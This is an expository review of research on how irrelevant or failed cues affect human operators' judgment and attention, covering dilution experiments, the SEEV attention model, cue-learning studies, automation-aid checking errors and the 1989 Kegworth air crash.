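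An ordinary detail may be evidence of an ordinary student, in which case a less extreme prediction would be correct. Tetlock and Boettger checked this for the items in their experiment, such as that the student was cheerful or played tennis a few times a month. They used an item only if at least 80% of 45 raters judged it worthless. Another 15 raters judged the items together, in case they meant something in combination, and 40 more were asked whether the items indicated an average student. Most still called them uninformative. The experiment again produced dilution, especially among participants who expected to have to justify their views. But the ratings show only what people believe about the items, and the true correlation with grades is unknown.

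A bead experiment by James Shanteau (1975) avoids this problem because the correct answer follows from the rules of probability. *Dilution Effects in Perceptual Information Integration* (Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment. Box A contained 70% white and 30% red beads, and box B the reverse. The experimenter drew beads from one box, putting each back before the next draw. After every two beads, participants estimated the probability that the box was A.

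If both boxes are equally likely at the start, two white beads (WW) give

P(A | WW) = 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 = 84.5%

A white bead multiplies the odds of box A by 7/3 and a red bead by 3/7, so a pair with one bead of each colour has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave the odds unchanged. Participants still became less confident with each such pair. The last column of the table shows the results of a simple averaging rule.

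| Beads drawn | Correct probability of A | Mean judgment | Averaging rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| WW | 84.5% | 69.3% | 69.2% |
| WWWR | 84.5% | 64.0% | 63.9% |
| WWWRWR | 84.5% | 60.6% | 60.9% |

Dilution is the further fall of 8.7 points, which is separate from the error in the first judgment, already 15 points too low. The beads also differ from the plants because each bead is evidence, even though the pair is uninformative. For an operator, the equivalent would be one new sign that the pump is failing and an equally strong sign that it is not.

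### Why would irrelevant evidence weaken a judgment?

One explanation is that people average pieces of evidence when they should add them up. In the rule behind the table, a white bead counts as 100, a red bead as 0, and the participant starts from an impression of 50 that weighs as much as 3.2 beads. After two white beads, the average is (3.2 × 50 + 2 × 100) / 5.2 = 69.2. Each mixed pair adds one white and one red bead, which pulls the average towards 50. The figure of 3.2 was chosen to fit, so the close match with three judgments is only modest support for this explanation. The same formula is also a sensible way to estimate the share of white beads in a box of unknown contents. Some participants may have answered that question instead, and the mixed pairs are relevant to it.

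Hotaling and colleagues tested averaging with 19 students, who assigned faces to one of two families. Each face was a blend of two photographs. The researchers blended the top and bottom halves separately, so one half could give strong evidence for a family and the other weak evidence for the same family. The students were less accurate with a strong and a weak half together than with the strong half alone. Averaging predicts this dilution, but it doesn't predict another result, that the students were more accurate with two weak halves than with one. The overall test for dilution treated thousands of trials from 19 people as independent, so it overstates the certainty of the result. A more convincing comparison, made within each person, showed more dilution when the two halves were set apart on the screen. The weak halves were useful evidence, so dilution can occur even when the added item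 is informative.

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley had a different explanation, based on similarity. A student who studies 3 hours a week resembles people's idea of a failing student. Tennis and house plants are not part of that idea, so they reduce the resemblance, and people become less confident that the student will get a bad grade. This explanation fits the student result well but the bead result less well. Three white beads and a red one match the contents of box A more closely than two white beads do, yet confidence in box A fell.

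Peters and Rothbart (2000), in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, refined the similarity account in two experiments. They concluded that an irrelevant detail changes how well the person being judged seems to fit the category behind the prediction. Depending on how typical the detail is of that category, it can weaken the prediction, strengthen it or leave it unchanged. The strengthening is a problem for averaging, because a neutral item should always pull the average towards the middle. It also means that irrelevant information will not always make an operator more cautious. A detail that matches the operator's picture of a failing pump, such as a rusty casing, might make a failure seem more likely even if rust has nothing to do with it.

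People may also assume that nobody would mention something irrelevant. This is a fair assumption in everyday conversation, and participants may extend it to whatever an experimenter gives them to read. In *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, Igou and Bless (2005) had participants judge a product from positive or negative information. Adding irrelevant information diluted the judgments, except when the researchers had cast doubt on whether the rules of conversation applied. They did this by telling participants beforehand that some of the information might not be relevant, according to a passage quoted in *The dilution effect* (Madsen, Hahn and Vorms, 2017).

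Madsen and colleagues presented the evidence as part of a murder trial so that it would not seem to come from the experimenter. They analysed data from 185 people, who rated the likelihood of guilt before and after reading the statements. When witnesses gave the statements, incriminating testimony alone raised the mean rating from 59 to 66. When a second witness added that the defendant took long strides and wore bright clothes, the rating went from 63 to 61. The researchers took this as evidence against the conversational explanation.

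Their evidence is weaker than it looks. The irrelevant statement came from an unreliable witness, which may have made the whole case seem doubtful. In the groups that read the same statements without named witnesses, the final ratings were almost identical, at 70 without the irrelevant details and 69 with them. Ratings rose less in the group that read the irrelevant details mostly because they started higher. The experimenters also chose which testimony to include, so participants could still assume that it mattered. A better argument, which Madsen and colleagues quote from Markus Kemmelmeier, is that dilution also occurs in accounting audits, where nobody has vouched for the relevance of the information and the other party may be trying to deceive the auditor.

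None of these explanations covers all the results, and several may be true at once. How irrelevant an item looks also seems to matter. In a 2022 master's thesis on personnel selection, Vilma Seth found that plainly uninformative details about job candidates had no effect on judgments, while details that merely seemed informative changed the ranking and made the judgments more variable. This is a single thesis, but it suggests that a reading with a technical name and a unit may be harder to ignore than a poster on the wall.

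### Do experts know what to leave out?

Shanteau (1992), in *How much information does an expert use?*, argued that experts differ from novices in their ability to tell relevant from irrelevant information, not in the amount of information they use. If so, experienced operators should be less prone to the errors that students make. But the claim is hard to test fairly. Researchers who identify experts by their good judgments will tend to pick people who ignore irrelevant cues, whether or not experience taught them to. A fair test would have to define expertise differently, such as by years on the job.

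Auditors are trained to weigh evidence, but irrelevant evidence still dilutes their judgments. *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode* (Eilifsen et al., 2017) studied this effect in auditors' assessments of fraud risk and looked for ways to reduce it. Brehmer (1980), in a paper abstracted by Holzworth, argued that nobody had shown that experience improves judgment in uncertain situations. People look for confirming cases, assume causes and disregard negative information, so they may repeat an error for years without noticing it.

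In *Competence in experts* (1992), Shanteau attributed the disagreement about expert ability to the fields researchers had chosen. Decision researchers had mostly studied experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had studied experts in stable fields such as physics. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus that expertise in decision making emerges only under certain conditions. Control rooms have features of both kinds of field. Pumps obey stable physical laws, which favours expertise, but they seldom fail, so operators have few chances to learn.

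### From students to operators

The learning experiments probably make it easier to learn to ignore an irrelevant cue than it is in real monitoring. Students see hundreds of cases in one sitting and are told the right answer after each, whereas an operator may see a pump fail five times in a career. Suppose that some unrelated condition, such as a particular colleague being on shift, is present half the time. The chance that it was present at four or more of the five failures is 19%. With ten such conditions, independent of each other, there is an 87% chance that at least one was present at four or more failures and would therefore look like a good predictor.

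Operators also get worse feedback. Connolly and Miklausich (1973), whose report Holzworth abstracts, pointed out that people usually acquire practical judgment where feedback is often wrong. In their experiment, errors in the feedback made performance worse, mainly because people applied their rules less consistently. Sometimes the operator's own action prevents them from learning whether it was needed. If an operator hears the roof fans, starts the standby pump and nothing breaks, the decision seems right, although the main pump might have kept running without trouble. In his 1981 dissertation, Colin Camerer tested a situation of this kind, in which outcomes depended on people's judgments instead of on the cues, and found that participants became overconfident in their predictions.

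Operators also have an advantage, because they know how the plant works. An operator can reason that the roof fans have no connection to the pump, whereas a student cannot tell whether colour or shape should matter to a fictitious disease. But such reasoning can also mislead people, as it did in the token game, where a reasonable belief about the mechanism led students to trust boxes that predicted nothing.

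The written descriptions resemble a shift handover or an incident report more than a control panel. But panel designers also choose what to show, so an operator may assume that each gauge is there for a reason. That assumption does not extend to smells or to noise through a wall. There seems to be no published test of dilution in control-room operators or pilots, so the size of the effect in their work is unknown.

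If dilution does occur there, operators will probably miss faults. At the confidence levels in the bead experiment, an operator who starts the standby pump whenever failure seems at least 65% likely would act on evidence as strong as two white beads (69.3%), but not on the same evidence with one uninformative pair added (64.0%). Like the orange frame on the new screen design, irrelevant information that is the same every hour would affect only the threshold, so the operator could restore the lost hits by acting at a lower level of confidence. If the amount of irrelevant information varied from hour to hour, sensitivity would fall as well.

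## Why does attention go to uninformative displays?

An uninformative display can cause an operator to miss a fault without influencing the operator's judgment. People see fine detail only close to the point they are looking at, so the operator of the cooling plant may overlook a rise in pump vibration while glancing at a flashing banner about a staff meeting. Human factors researchers predict such glances with the SEEV (salience, effort, expectancy and value) model. An ideal operator would rely on expectancy and value, looking wherever something important is likely to change. But salience and effort also affect where people look, whether or not the display is informative.

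### The four factors

Salience is how strongly a display attracts attention through its physical properties, such as brightness or flashing. Effort is the work of moving the eyes or head to the display. Expectancy is how likely the operator thinks it is that something new will appear there, and value is how much it matters to see it. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, combine the four in a weighted sum:

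P(AOI) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

An AOI is an area of interest, such as a gauge or a window. The capital letters describe the display and its surroundings, and the lowercase letters are weights for how strongly each of the four factors directs the operator's attention. P is meant to be the probability of looking at the area, but the sum can be negative or exceed 1. If the sums for all the areas are positive, dividing each by their total gives that area's share of looks.

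Gore and colleagues built the formula into MIDAS, a program that simulates people working with machines, and set the four factors as follows:

- Salience belongs to an event, not to a display. It ranges from 1 for a change without any increase in brightness to 4 for flashing, and it counts until the simulated operator has looked at the event and detected it.
- Effort is the angle between the current point of gaze and the display, divided by 90 degrees, with a maximum of 1. A gauge 45 degrees away has an effort of 0.5.
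- Expectancy ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on how often the display changes unpredictably. The horizon line on an attitude indicator has a high expectancy in turbulence. An altimeter has none during a steady descent, because its rate of change is constant.
- Value is the importance of each task times the relevance of the display to that task, added up over all tasks. Suppose avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8 and holding speed and heading 0.2. A front window with a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second has a value of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5.

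With all four weights at 1, a worthless flashing event scores at least 3, even if the operator has to turn 90 degrees to see it, while a gauge with no salient event scores at most 2.

Expectancy and effort can each be a good or a bad reason for looking at a display. A randomly jittering reading changes often but may contain no information, so an ideal monitor would not rely on rate of change alone. Turning to a distant gauge takes time the operator could spend on other displays, so even an ideal monitor would take some account of effort.

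### A gauge and a flashing banner

Another version of the model multiplies expectancy by value instead of adding them. With every weight set to 1, the score is then

score = salience − effort + expectancy × value

In this invented example, the operator's screen has a valuable pump gauge that is slightly out of the way and a worthless flashing banner. Both change equally often.

| Display | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Score with product | Score with sum |
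|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump gauge | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Flashing banner | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

In the product version, the banner gets 3 of 8 points, so the operator gives it 37.5% of looks even though it cannot help. An ideal operator who went only by expectancy times value would never look at it, because its expectancy is 2 and its value is 0.

In the sum version, the banner gets 56% of looks. Without salience and effort, it would still get 2 of 7 points, or 29%, because it changes often. The sum is therefore a poor standard for an ideal monitor, although it may describe real people well. An operator who has learned that one corner of the screen is always changing may keep checking it even after learning that the changes don't matter.

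The example also exaggerates the problem in one respect. If salience stops counting once the operator has detected the event, as it does in MIDAS, a continuously flashing banner will attract the operator's first look but may not keep attracting later ones. Operators would find it harder to get used to a banner that keeps showing new messages.

### How well does the model predict where pilots look?

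SEEV predicts routine scanning well. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) reports that it accounted for more than 90% of the variance in how pilots divided their looking time among areas in three general aviation studies, and for 75% in a simulated Boeing 747 cockpit. *NT-SEEV* (Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, 2009) gives a correlation of 0.85 for the 747 data, or 72% of the variance. In *SEEV Modeler*, Rheem, Steelman and Gutzwiller (2021) tested a version with a graphical interface on eye movements in driving scenarios. It fitted about as well as earlier mathematical versions but had limitations that they wanted to fix before the final release.

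These results are better evidence for expectancy and value than for salience. Few things flash during a routine flight, so a model could get the salience term badly wrong and still predict normal scanning. In *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces*, Steelman, McCarley and Wickens also point out that a salient alert can go unnoticed, because noticing it also depends on the task and the surrounding displays.

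N-SEEV, an extension of the SEEV model, predicts whether people will notice a particular event (the N stands for noticing). It also predicts how attention divides among displays, how likely the eye is to move from one display to another, and how many eye movements it takes to reach a new event (Steelman-Allen, McCarley and colleagues, *N-SEEV*, 2009). A simulated eye scans the cockpit as SEEV predicts until an event appears. How soon the eye reaches the event depends on where it is looking at the time and on the event's salience, expectancy and value. Researchers run the simulation many times and count the event as missed whenever the eye does not reach it within 7.5 seconds.

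The simulated eye makes two fixations per second, so it has 15 chances to find the event. Suppose each of the operator's looks has an independent 10% chance of landing on the vibration reading. If the reading changes without attracting the eye, the chance of missing the change is 0.9¹⁵, or 21%. If a banner then takes 37.5% of all looks and the other displays lose looks in proportion, the vibration reading gets 6.25%, and the chance of a miss rises to 38%. The operator now misses almost twice as many changes, even without using the banner as evidence.

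In a simulator study, N-SEEV's predictions correlated above 0.95 with how quickly and how often people noticed changes in flight mode annunciators, the small labels that show what the autopilot is doing. But the researchers had chosen the scan rate and the 7.5-second limit to best fit these data, so this was not an independent test.

Wickens and colleagues then compared the model with 25 studies of pilots facing unexpected events in realistic flight simulators, such as another aircraft entering the runway. On average, pilots missed 32% of these events. When the event was outside the window and was the first surprise of the experiment, they missed 50%, compared with 23% for later surprises. Across six conditions, the predicted miss rates correlated 0.73 with the observed ones, and all were within 14 percentage points. With only six data points, a correlation at least this strong, positive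 or negative, would occur by chance about 10% of the time. The researchers also acknowledge that they had no firm basis for the 7.5-second limit other than how well it fitted the data in this study and the annunciator study. The model is therefore more convincing as a description of scanning than as a predictor of misses.

One comparison in this analysis shows that a useful display can take too much attention. Pilots who flew with a "highway in the sky", a three-dimensional picture of their route on a cockpit screen, missed 55% of completely unexpected events outside the window, while pilots without it missed 33%. The highway helps pilots follow the route but is irrelevant to whether the runway is clear. The researchers reproduced the effect by raising the expectancy and value of the attitude display to 1, without making it more salient. A pilot can therefore neglect the window for reasons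 that make sense for following the route.

Designers can use models like these to try out a display before anyone has built it. Steelman and McCarley (2017), in *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces*, recommend them for narrowing down possible layouts. In one such trial, Wickens and colleagues predicted that a pilot who had to monitor a cockpit traffic display would miss 52% of completely unexpected outside events, and 83% while also dealing with an engine failure. No pilots took part, and the model assumed that a single pilot was doing all the work.

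### Faults that attract no attention

Operators also make the reverse error and overlook a serious fault because nothing about it stands out. In the autopilot study by Vreuls and colleagues, pilots missed failures in which the autopilot went dead about eight times as often as failures in which it slowly drove the aircraft off course. According to Gawron, dead failures in pitch, the up-and-down movement of the nose, took the longest to detect. Some pilots noticed a failure but identified the wrong axis, disconnected the wrong one or switched off the whole autopilot.

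According to SEEV, a dead autopilot is hard to notice because it does not change any reading at first, so there is no salient event and the pilot has no new reason to look. But a drifting aircraft also provides more evidence of a fault than one that is still on course, so even a pilot who never looked away from the instruments would probably have detected the drift sooner than the dead autopilot. The caution light that reduced misses was both conspicuous and informative, so its effect is consistent with either explanation.

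A later experiment suggests that the number of looks is only part of the explanation. Beringer and Harris (1997), whose work Gawron also reviews, had 24 pilots fly a simulator with several malfunctions. When a fault rolled the aircraft by 12 to 15 degrees per second, the pilots reacted within 1 to 5 seconds. When the attitude indicator slowly drifted from the true attitude, they took 13 to 263 seconds. Pilots look at this instrument often, so most had probably looked at the wrong reading many times before they realised it was wrong.

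### How do people learn which cues to attend to?

SEEV does not explain how people learn expectancy and value. RASHNL, a model that Kruschke and Johansen published in 1999, describes how attention to cues changes with experience. It extends an earlier model that stores past cases and predicts the outcome of a new case from the most similar ones. A cue that receives more attention has more weight in the similarity between two cases. After each outcome, attention shifts quickly towards the cues that would have given a better prediction, and the model keeps part of the shift for later cases. An irrelevant cue sometimes predicts the outcome by chance, so some of these shifts go towards it.

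In RASHNL, total attention is limited, and each cue has a fixed salience that depends only on its appearance. A salient irrelevant cue should therefore leave less attention for a valid one. If a bright lamp on the cooling plant's panel lights up at random, the operator should learn less from a dim lamp that predicts pump failures.

Edgell and several co-workers had proposed a different explanation in 1992. They thought that people often misremember which value of an inconspicuous cue they saw, so the cue seems less valid than it is. Edgell and colleagues illustrate this with a cue that is red or blue. Disease X occurs in 70% of blue cases and 30% of red ones. If people misremember the colour in 20% of cases, they will believe that they saw X in

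0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%

of blue cases. On the scale from 0 to 0.5, the cue's apparent validity falls from 0.2 to 0.12. In general, an error rate of e multiplies the apparent validity by 1 − 2e.

This error has no effect for an irrelevant cue. If X occurs in half of blue cases and half of red ones, mixing up the colours still gives an estimate of 50%. On the memory account, making an irrelevant cue more or less salient should therefore not change how much people use a valid cue. RASHNL predicts that it will, so experiments can distinguish the two accounts.

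The results of those tests conflict. In a 1996 study, Edgell's group paired a valid cue with an irrelevant one of either high or low salience. The students used the valid cue about equally in both cases. A repeat of the study also found only a slight difference, but in the opposite direction. Kruschke and Johansen argued that the study had too little statistical power, and they found the effect that RASHNL predicts. However, they had trouble finding cues that produced it and eventually used pairs of words. On each trial, students saw one word from each pair, in varying order. Edgell and colleagues object that the students may not have realised that the words were values of two separate cues.

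Neither account easily explains the results of three later experiments by Edgell and colleagues. The first two were the diagnosis experiments with the colour, shape and size of a figure. In earlier work, students had used these three cues equally when only one was valid. RASHNL should therefore assign them equal salience and predict equal use when any two are valid. The table shows how much students used each valid cue after practice, when every valid cue had a validity of 0.2.

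| Valid cues | Circle usually means disease O | Circle usually means disease X |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 0.130 and 0.153 | 0.149 and 0.041 |
| Shape and size | 0.132 and 0.058 | 0.027 and 0.058 |
| Colour and size | 0.158 and 0.083 | 0.109 and 0.057 |

In the experiment where a circle usually meant O, students used size significantly less than either shape or colour. The researchers concluded that a single fixed salience for each cue cannot explain how people use them. The second experiment casts doubt on part of this test. If students used shape more because a circle looks like the letter O, that resemblance may also have made shape seem as salient as colour and size in the earlier work. But the resemblance would not explain why students used size only about half as much as colour when shape was irrelevant. The results therefore still count against RASHNL, though less than the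 full table suggests.

The third experiment tested the memory account with a single cue. One group of students saw a triangle that was either small or much larger, a highly salient difference. The other group saw either a triangle or a square, a less salient difference. The cue had a validity of 0.25 in both groups. If students in the second group had misremembered the shape in 20% of cases, the cue's apparent validity would have been 0.15. Utilization was 0.242 in the first group and 0.236 in the second, and the difference was far from significant (p = 0.886). RASHNL predicts this result, because a single cue does not compete with other cues for attention. Still, one shape may be easy to remember when nothing else is on the screen, so memory errors could matter more with several cues.

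Edgell and colleagues used an older model in which a person attends to one thing on each trial, such as a cue, a combination of cues or the base rate. It reproduced the students' answers almost perfectly. But it had six adjustable numbers to match eight response rates in each condition, so a close match was nearly inevitable. The estimates also varied without any obvious pattern. Students supposedly attended to useless information on 4% of trials in one condition and 77% in another.

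It is therefore still unclear whether a salient irrelevant cue takes weight from a valid one when people can see both together. Edgell's students could see colour, shape and size in one look because these were features of the same figure. Kruschke and Johansen's students had to read two separate words, which may be why their cues competed and Edgell's did not. Displays in a control room are usually even further apart, and an operator cannot look at an irrelevant display and a valid one at once, so the two compete for looks under either account.

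### Looking without processing

Operators can look at the right display without using what it shows. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch studied this in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), using a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an automated aid gave a diagnosis. Participants, all engineering students, could check it by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which showed its reading for ten seconds. The computer recorded every click. After a series of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one that the readings clearly contradicted.

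In the first experiment, 18 participants followed the wrong diagnosis. Seven had not checked everything they needed to, but the other 11 had opened all the necessary readings and still missed the error. Participants who discovered the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Those who missed it spent no longer than usual, which suggests that the readings hadn't surprised them.

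The second experiment tested this explanation more directly. As soon as a participant had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown. Of 88 participants, 11 had followed the aid. Six had not checked all the necessary readings, and four of the five who had could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. The fourth could not recall how two readings were related, although he had opened both, according to the log. The fifth knew about all the contradictory information but followed the aid anyway, and he could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 who had rejected the wrong diagnosis, all but 4 could recall everything they had checked.

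Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and mention a similar finding by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), in which pilots in a simulator looked at a mode indicator and still made mode errors. The 747 data that SEEV predicted so well came from the same study, so a model can evidently predict where pilots look without predicting what they take in. N-SEEV cannot account for such errors because it counts an event as noticed once the eye reaches it. MIDAS comes closer to accounting for them because its simulated operator has to look at a display long enough to understand it.

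The evidence for looking without seeing is suggestive, but it comes from very few people. The three who reported a normal nitrogen flow may have read the low value, given it too little weight and then remembered what the aid had led them to expect. Asking participants about the reading before they decide would help to separate this explanation from looking without seeing, although the question itself would draw attention to the reading.

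## What happens when a trusted cue stops being valid?

Operators often keep using a cue after it stops being valid, because it may look the same as before. In the cooling plant, a vibration sensor with a damp cable still shows a number in the usual place and units. Before the operator can stop relying on it, they have to notice that something is wrong and trace the problem to the sensor. They also need another source of the information, and have to use it.

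### A backup display that few people used

Youmans and Ohlsson (2005), in *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure*, tested whether people switch to a backup display when the one they trained on fails. In the first of two experiments, 181 students ran a simulated juice factory. On each trial, they chose how many gallons from each of two input tanks to add to a mixing tank. They had to produce as much juice as possible without overheating the mixing tank, so they needed to know how hot the liquids were. The top half of the screen showed the temperatures as colours, from deep blue to deep red, and the bottom half showed the same temperatures on gauges.

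Each student practised with only one of the displays. The researchers then explained the other one and told the students to switch displays if they had trouble with either. Next, the students did three rounds with both displays on the screen and a target of 150 gallons per round. For two thirds of the students, one display failed about halfway through every round and showed the liquid in both input tanks as cool, whatever its real temperature.

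The students could notice the failure in two ways. The displays disagreed, which showed that one of them was wrong but not which one. The mixing tank also got hotter after the student had added supposedly cool juice, which showed that the display with the cool readings was wrong. The table gives the share of students who completed each round without overheating the tank.

| Practised with | Failed display | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
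|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Colours | 6% | 16% | 36% |
| Colours | Gauges | 60% | 73% | 70% |
| Colours | None | 66% | 76% | 83% |
| Gauges | Gauges | 23% | 40% | 50% |
| Gauges | Colours | 70% | 67% | 70% |
| Gauges | None | 66% | 62% | 69% |

Students did about as well as the no-failure groups when the display they had not practised with failed, so the disagreement between the displays did little harm by itself. When the practised display failed, most of them overheated the tank. The effect was weaker for gauges, and by the third round the difference between 50% and 70% was no longer statistically significant. The gauge group may still not have recovered, because with about 30 students per group, the margin of error on that difference is about 24 percentage points.

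Some of the students who failed may have switched to the backup display and then struggled because they had never practised on it. A comparison group whose practised display went blank would have shown how much of the loss came from lack of practice with the backup, but the experiment did not include one.

The second experiment, with 36 students in four groups of nine, measured how long they took over each decision. Decision times did not change significantly in the three trials after the failure, although students who noticed it and looked for better information should have slowed down. Students whose practised colours failed did reduce their average input of juice, by roughly one gallon between the first and second rounds and by about another gallon before the third. Smaller inputs delayed the overheating, but students then needed more trials to reach 150 gallons.

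Youmans and Ohlsson concluded that the students adapted by changing their decision rule rather than switching to the other display. The students became more cautious but probably gave the failed cue much the same weight as before. Similarly, an operator might respond to unexplained pump trips by running the plant at lower load, which may prevent some damage but does not help identify which instrument is reliable.

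The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The researchers did not track the students' eyes, and a moderate slowdown could have gone undetected in groups of nine. They also reported the change in input only for the group whose practised colours failed, so students in the other groups may have learned to add less juice too. In the group whose colours failed, the number who succeeded rose from one of nine to four over the three rounds, and some of them may have succeeded by switching.

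### Are people who are good with cues better protected?

Some researchers treat cue utilization as a skill that differs from person to person. The term here means the ability to acquire cues and apply them quickly, unlike in the experiments by Edgell and colleagues, where utilization was the weight of one particular cue. Sturman, Wiggins and colleagues (2019), in *Control Room Operators’ Cue Utilization Predicts Cognitive Resource Consumption*, measured it in 38 controllers of Australian electricity networks with an online test called EXPERTise 2.0. The test has five tasks, here adapted to power distribution:

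- **Identification:** Controllers select the area of most concern in a diagram of a substation. Faster answers indicate higher cue utilization.
- **Recognition:** They see a diagram for a limited time and then choose which condition it showed. The score is the number of correct answers.
- **Association:** They rate how closely two phrases are related, such as "overhead lines" and "low voltage". Ratings that vary more, relative to the time taken, count as better.
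- **Discrimination:** They choose a response to a scenario and rate how important each feature was to that choice. A wider spread of ratings counts as better.
- **Prioritization:** They have 90 seconds to select information about a problem from a list. Working through the list from top to bottom indicates lower cue utilization.

A statistical procedure divided the controllers into 14 with higher and 24 with lower cue utilization. The two groups did not differ significantly in years of experience as network controllers, so the test does not simply measure time on the job.

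The controllers then did their normal work for two 20-minute periods while a sensor on the forehead measured oxygen in the blood of the prefrontal cortex, a sign of mental effort. In the first period, oxygenation rose by 1.1% from its resting level in the higher group and by 2.2% in the lower group. The results were almost the same in the second period. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for how demanding the controllers had found the work. The groups' eye movements did not differ, although the researchers had expected them to.

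Sturman and colleagues interpret the result as showing that people who are good at using cues have a lower mental load, which should leave them more capacity when something unexpected happens. They also describe an earlier rail simulation in which a second task impaired performance in people with lower cue utilization but not in those with higher. However, the control-room study did not measure errors, so it cannot show that the higher group would have detected more faults.

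The test is also a poor measure of whether people use the right cues. Of the five tasks, only recognition is scored on correct answers. The others give higher scores for speed, sharp distinctions or the order in which people look for information. An operator who quickly and confidently relies on a failed sensor could do well on several of them.

In *Operators who readily acquire patterns and cues, risk being miscued*, Brouwers, Wiggins and Griffin (2018) tested what happens to these operators when conditions change. They assessed the cue utilization of 75 students, who then spent 24 minutes controlling simulated trains. The students had to reroute some trains according to a rule that matched trains to tracks. The order of the trains followed a hidden pattern, which students could use to predict the next movement and reduce their work. The pattern changed abruptly three times.

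Response times and the students' own descriptions of the pattern suggest that students who were sensitive to cues and had detected the pattern were more likely to be misled when it changed. The researchers call this miscueing. These students' performance declined only temporarily, and further changes did not affect it. Sensitivity to cues may therefore make the first change more dangerous but help people adapt later.

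In the juice factory, by contrast, many students still failed in the third round. The students in the rail simulation may have recovered more easily because a train that broke the pattern directly contradicted their prediction. The failed juice display always showed plausible temperatures, so students had to compare it with something else to see that it was wrong. A damp vibration sensor is more like the juice display.

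Whether fast learning of cues is worth the risk depends on how often conditions change and how serious a mistake would be. Suppose that anticipating a pattern saves an operator 2 seconds on each of 200 trains, but makes the operator 10 seconds late for each of 5 trains after the pattern changes. The operator saves 400 seconds and loses 50. If a 10-second delay only makes a train late, the shortcut is clearly worthwhile, but if it can cause a collision, the time saved doesn't justify the risk. Most cues in a control room stay valid for a long time, so relying on them often helps and rarely does harm, but operators also get little practice in giving up a cue.

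### When an irrelevant cue selects the rule

An irrelevant cue can also change what a valid cue means to an operator. Psychologists call this knowledge partitioning. People store what they know in separate parcels, and a feature of the situation determines which parcel they use. *Knowledge Partitioning in Multiple Cue Probability Learning* (Little and Lewandowsky, 2006) describes two experiments on this, with 20 participants each. The participants learned to categorise figures by how much of each was shaded. The figures also differed in colour, which was irrelevant. After training, they saw the same figures in both colours.

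Of the participants who had learned the probabilities accurately, 10 in the first experiment and 6 in the second ignored the colour. Another 9 in the first and 6 in the second had learned two opposite rules. As the shading increased, they chose category A more often when the item was in one colour and less often when it was in the other. They used colour to decide how to interpret the shading, not as direct evidence for either category.

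As with the command and position of the sticking shut-off valve, a linear regression could give shading and colour a weight of zero even though the participant used both. This happens if, for example, shading has a weight of 0.6 in one colour and −0.6 in the other, and both colours are equally common at every level of shading. A separate regression for each colour would reveal the two rules. Little and Lewandowsky also argue that the results contradict models such as RASHNL, which shift attention between cues but cannot store separate rules.

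An operator of two cooling plants might learn that a wide-open valve is normal on the older plant, which has grey screens. On the newer plant, which has blue screens, the operator might learn that it is a sign of a weak pump. If the owner gives the old plant blue screens, the operator may start to suspect a working pump there. This example is an extrapolation from a laboratory task in which only about half of the successful learners partitioned their knowledge. Separate rules are sensible when the context matters. Pilots who change aircraft types, for instance, need to know which of their old rules still apply.

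### Kegworth, 1989

On 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737-400 crashed near Kegworth, just short of the runway at East Midlands Airport, after its pilots shut down the wrong engine. The crash killed 47 of the 126 people on board. *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990) gives the findings of the official British investigation.

The aircraft was climbing through 28,300 feet when part of a fan blade broke off in the left engine. The airflow through the engine's compressor repeatedly broke down, which made the aircraft shudder, and the pilots noticed a smell of fire. They had no fire warning. The commander switched off the autopilot and took control. When he asked which engine was causing the trouble, the first officer began to say "left" and then said it was the right engine. About 19 seconds after the trouble started, the commander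 told him to throttle back the right engine.

The first officer could not remember afterwards what he had seen, so it is not clear which cue led him to choose the right-hand engine. The recorded data show that this engine was running steadily, while the left engine's fan speed fluctuated. But the left engine's fan speed was relatively stable for six seconds between two of the fluctuations, and Trimble suggests that the first officer may have looked at the instruments only then. He may also have had trouble interpreting them.

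The commander suspected the right engine for a different reason. He thought the smoke was coming forward from the passenger cabin, which he believed got most of its air from that engine. According to Trimble, this reasoning might have worked fairly well on other aircraft the commander had flown, but on the 737-400 some of the cabin air also came from the left engine.

SHP Online's *Kegworth air crash, 1989*, a trade-press retelling, presents this inference as the reason for the mistake. Trimble doubts that it influenced the commander much in the few seconds before he acted. The pilots had noticed the fumes in the cockpit, and the commander did not ask about smoke in the cabin until after the shutdown. Trimble thinks it more likely that the commander accepted the first officer's judgment, believing it was based on the instruments. If so, the outdated cue may have supported a decision the commander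 had made for another reason.

Throttling back the right engine then seemed to confirm the diagnosis, because the shuddering stopped within a second or two. This is normally strong evidence, since reducing an engine's power should relieve the shuddering only if that engine is damaged. Trimble concludes that the shuddering most probably stopped because the crew had just disconnected the autothrottle, the system that sets engine power automatically.

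The damaged left engine could no longer sustain the power needed for the climb. The autothrottle, reacting to the engine's changing fan speed, had happened to move the left throttle to a slightly lower setting. When the crew disconnected the autothrottle, the left throttle stayed there, and the engine could run at that setting without further surges. The crew closed the right throttle almost exactly when the left engine began its final recovery.

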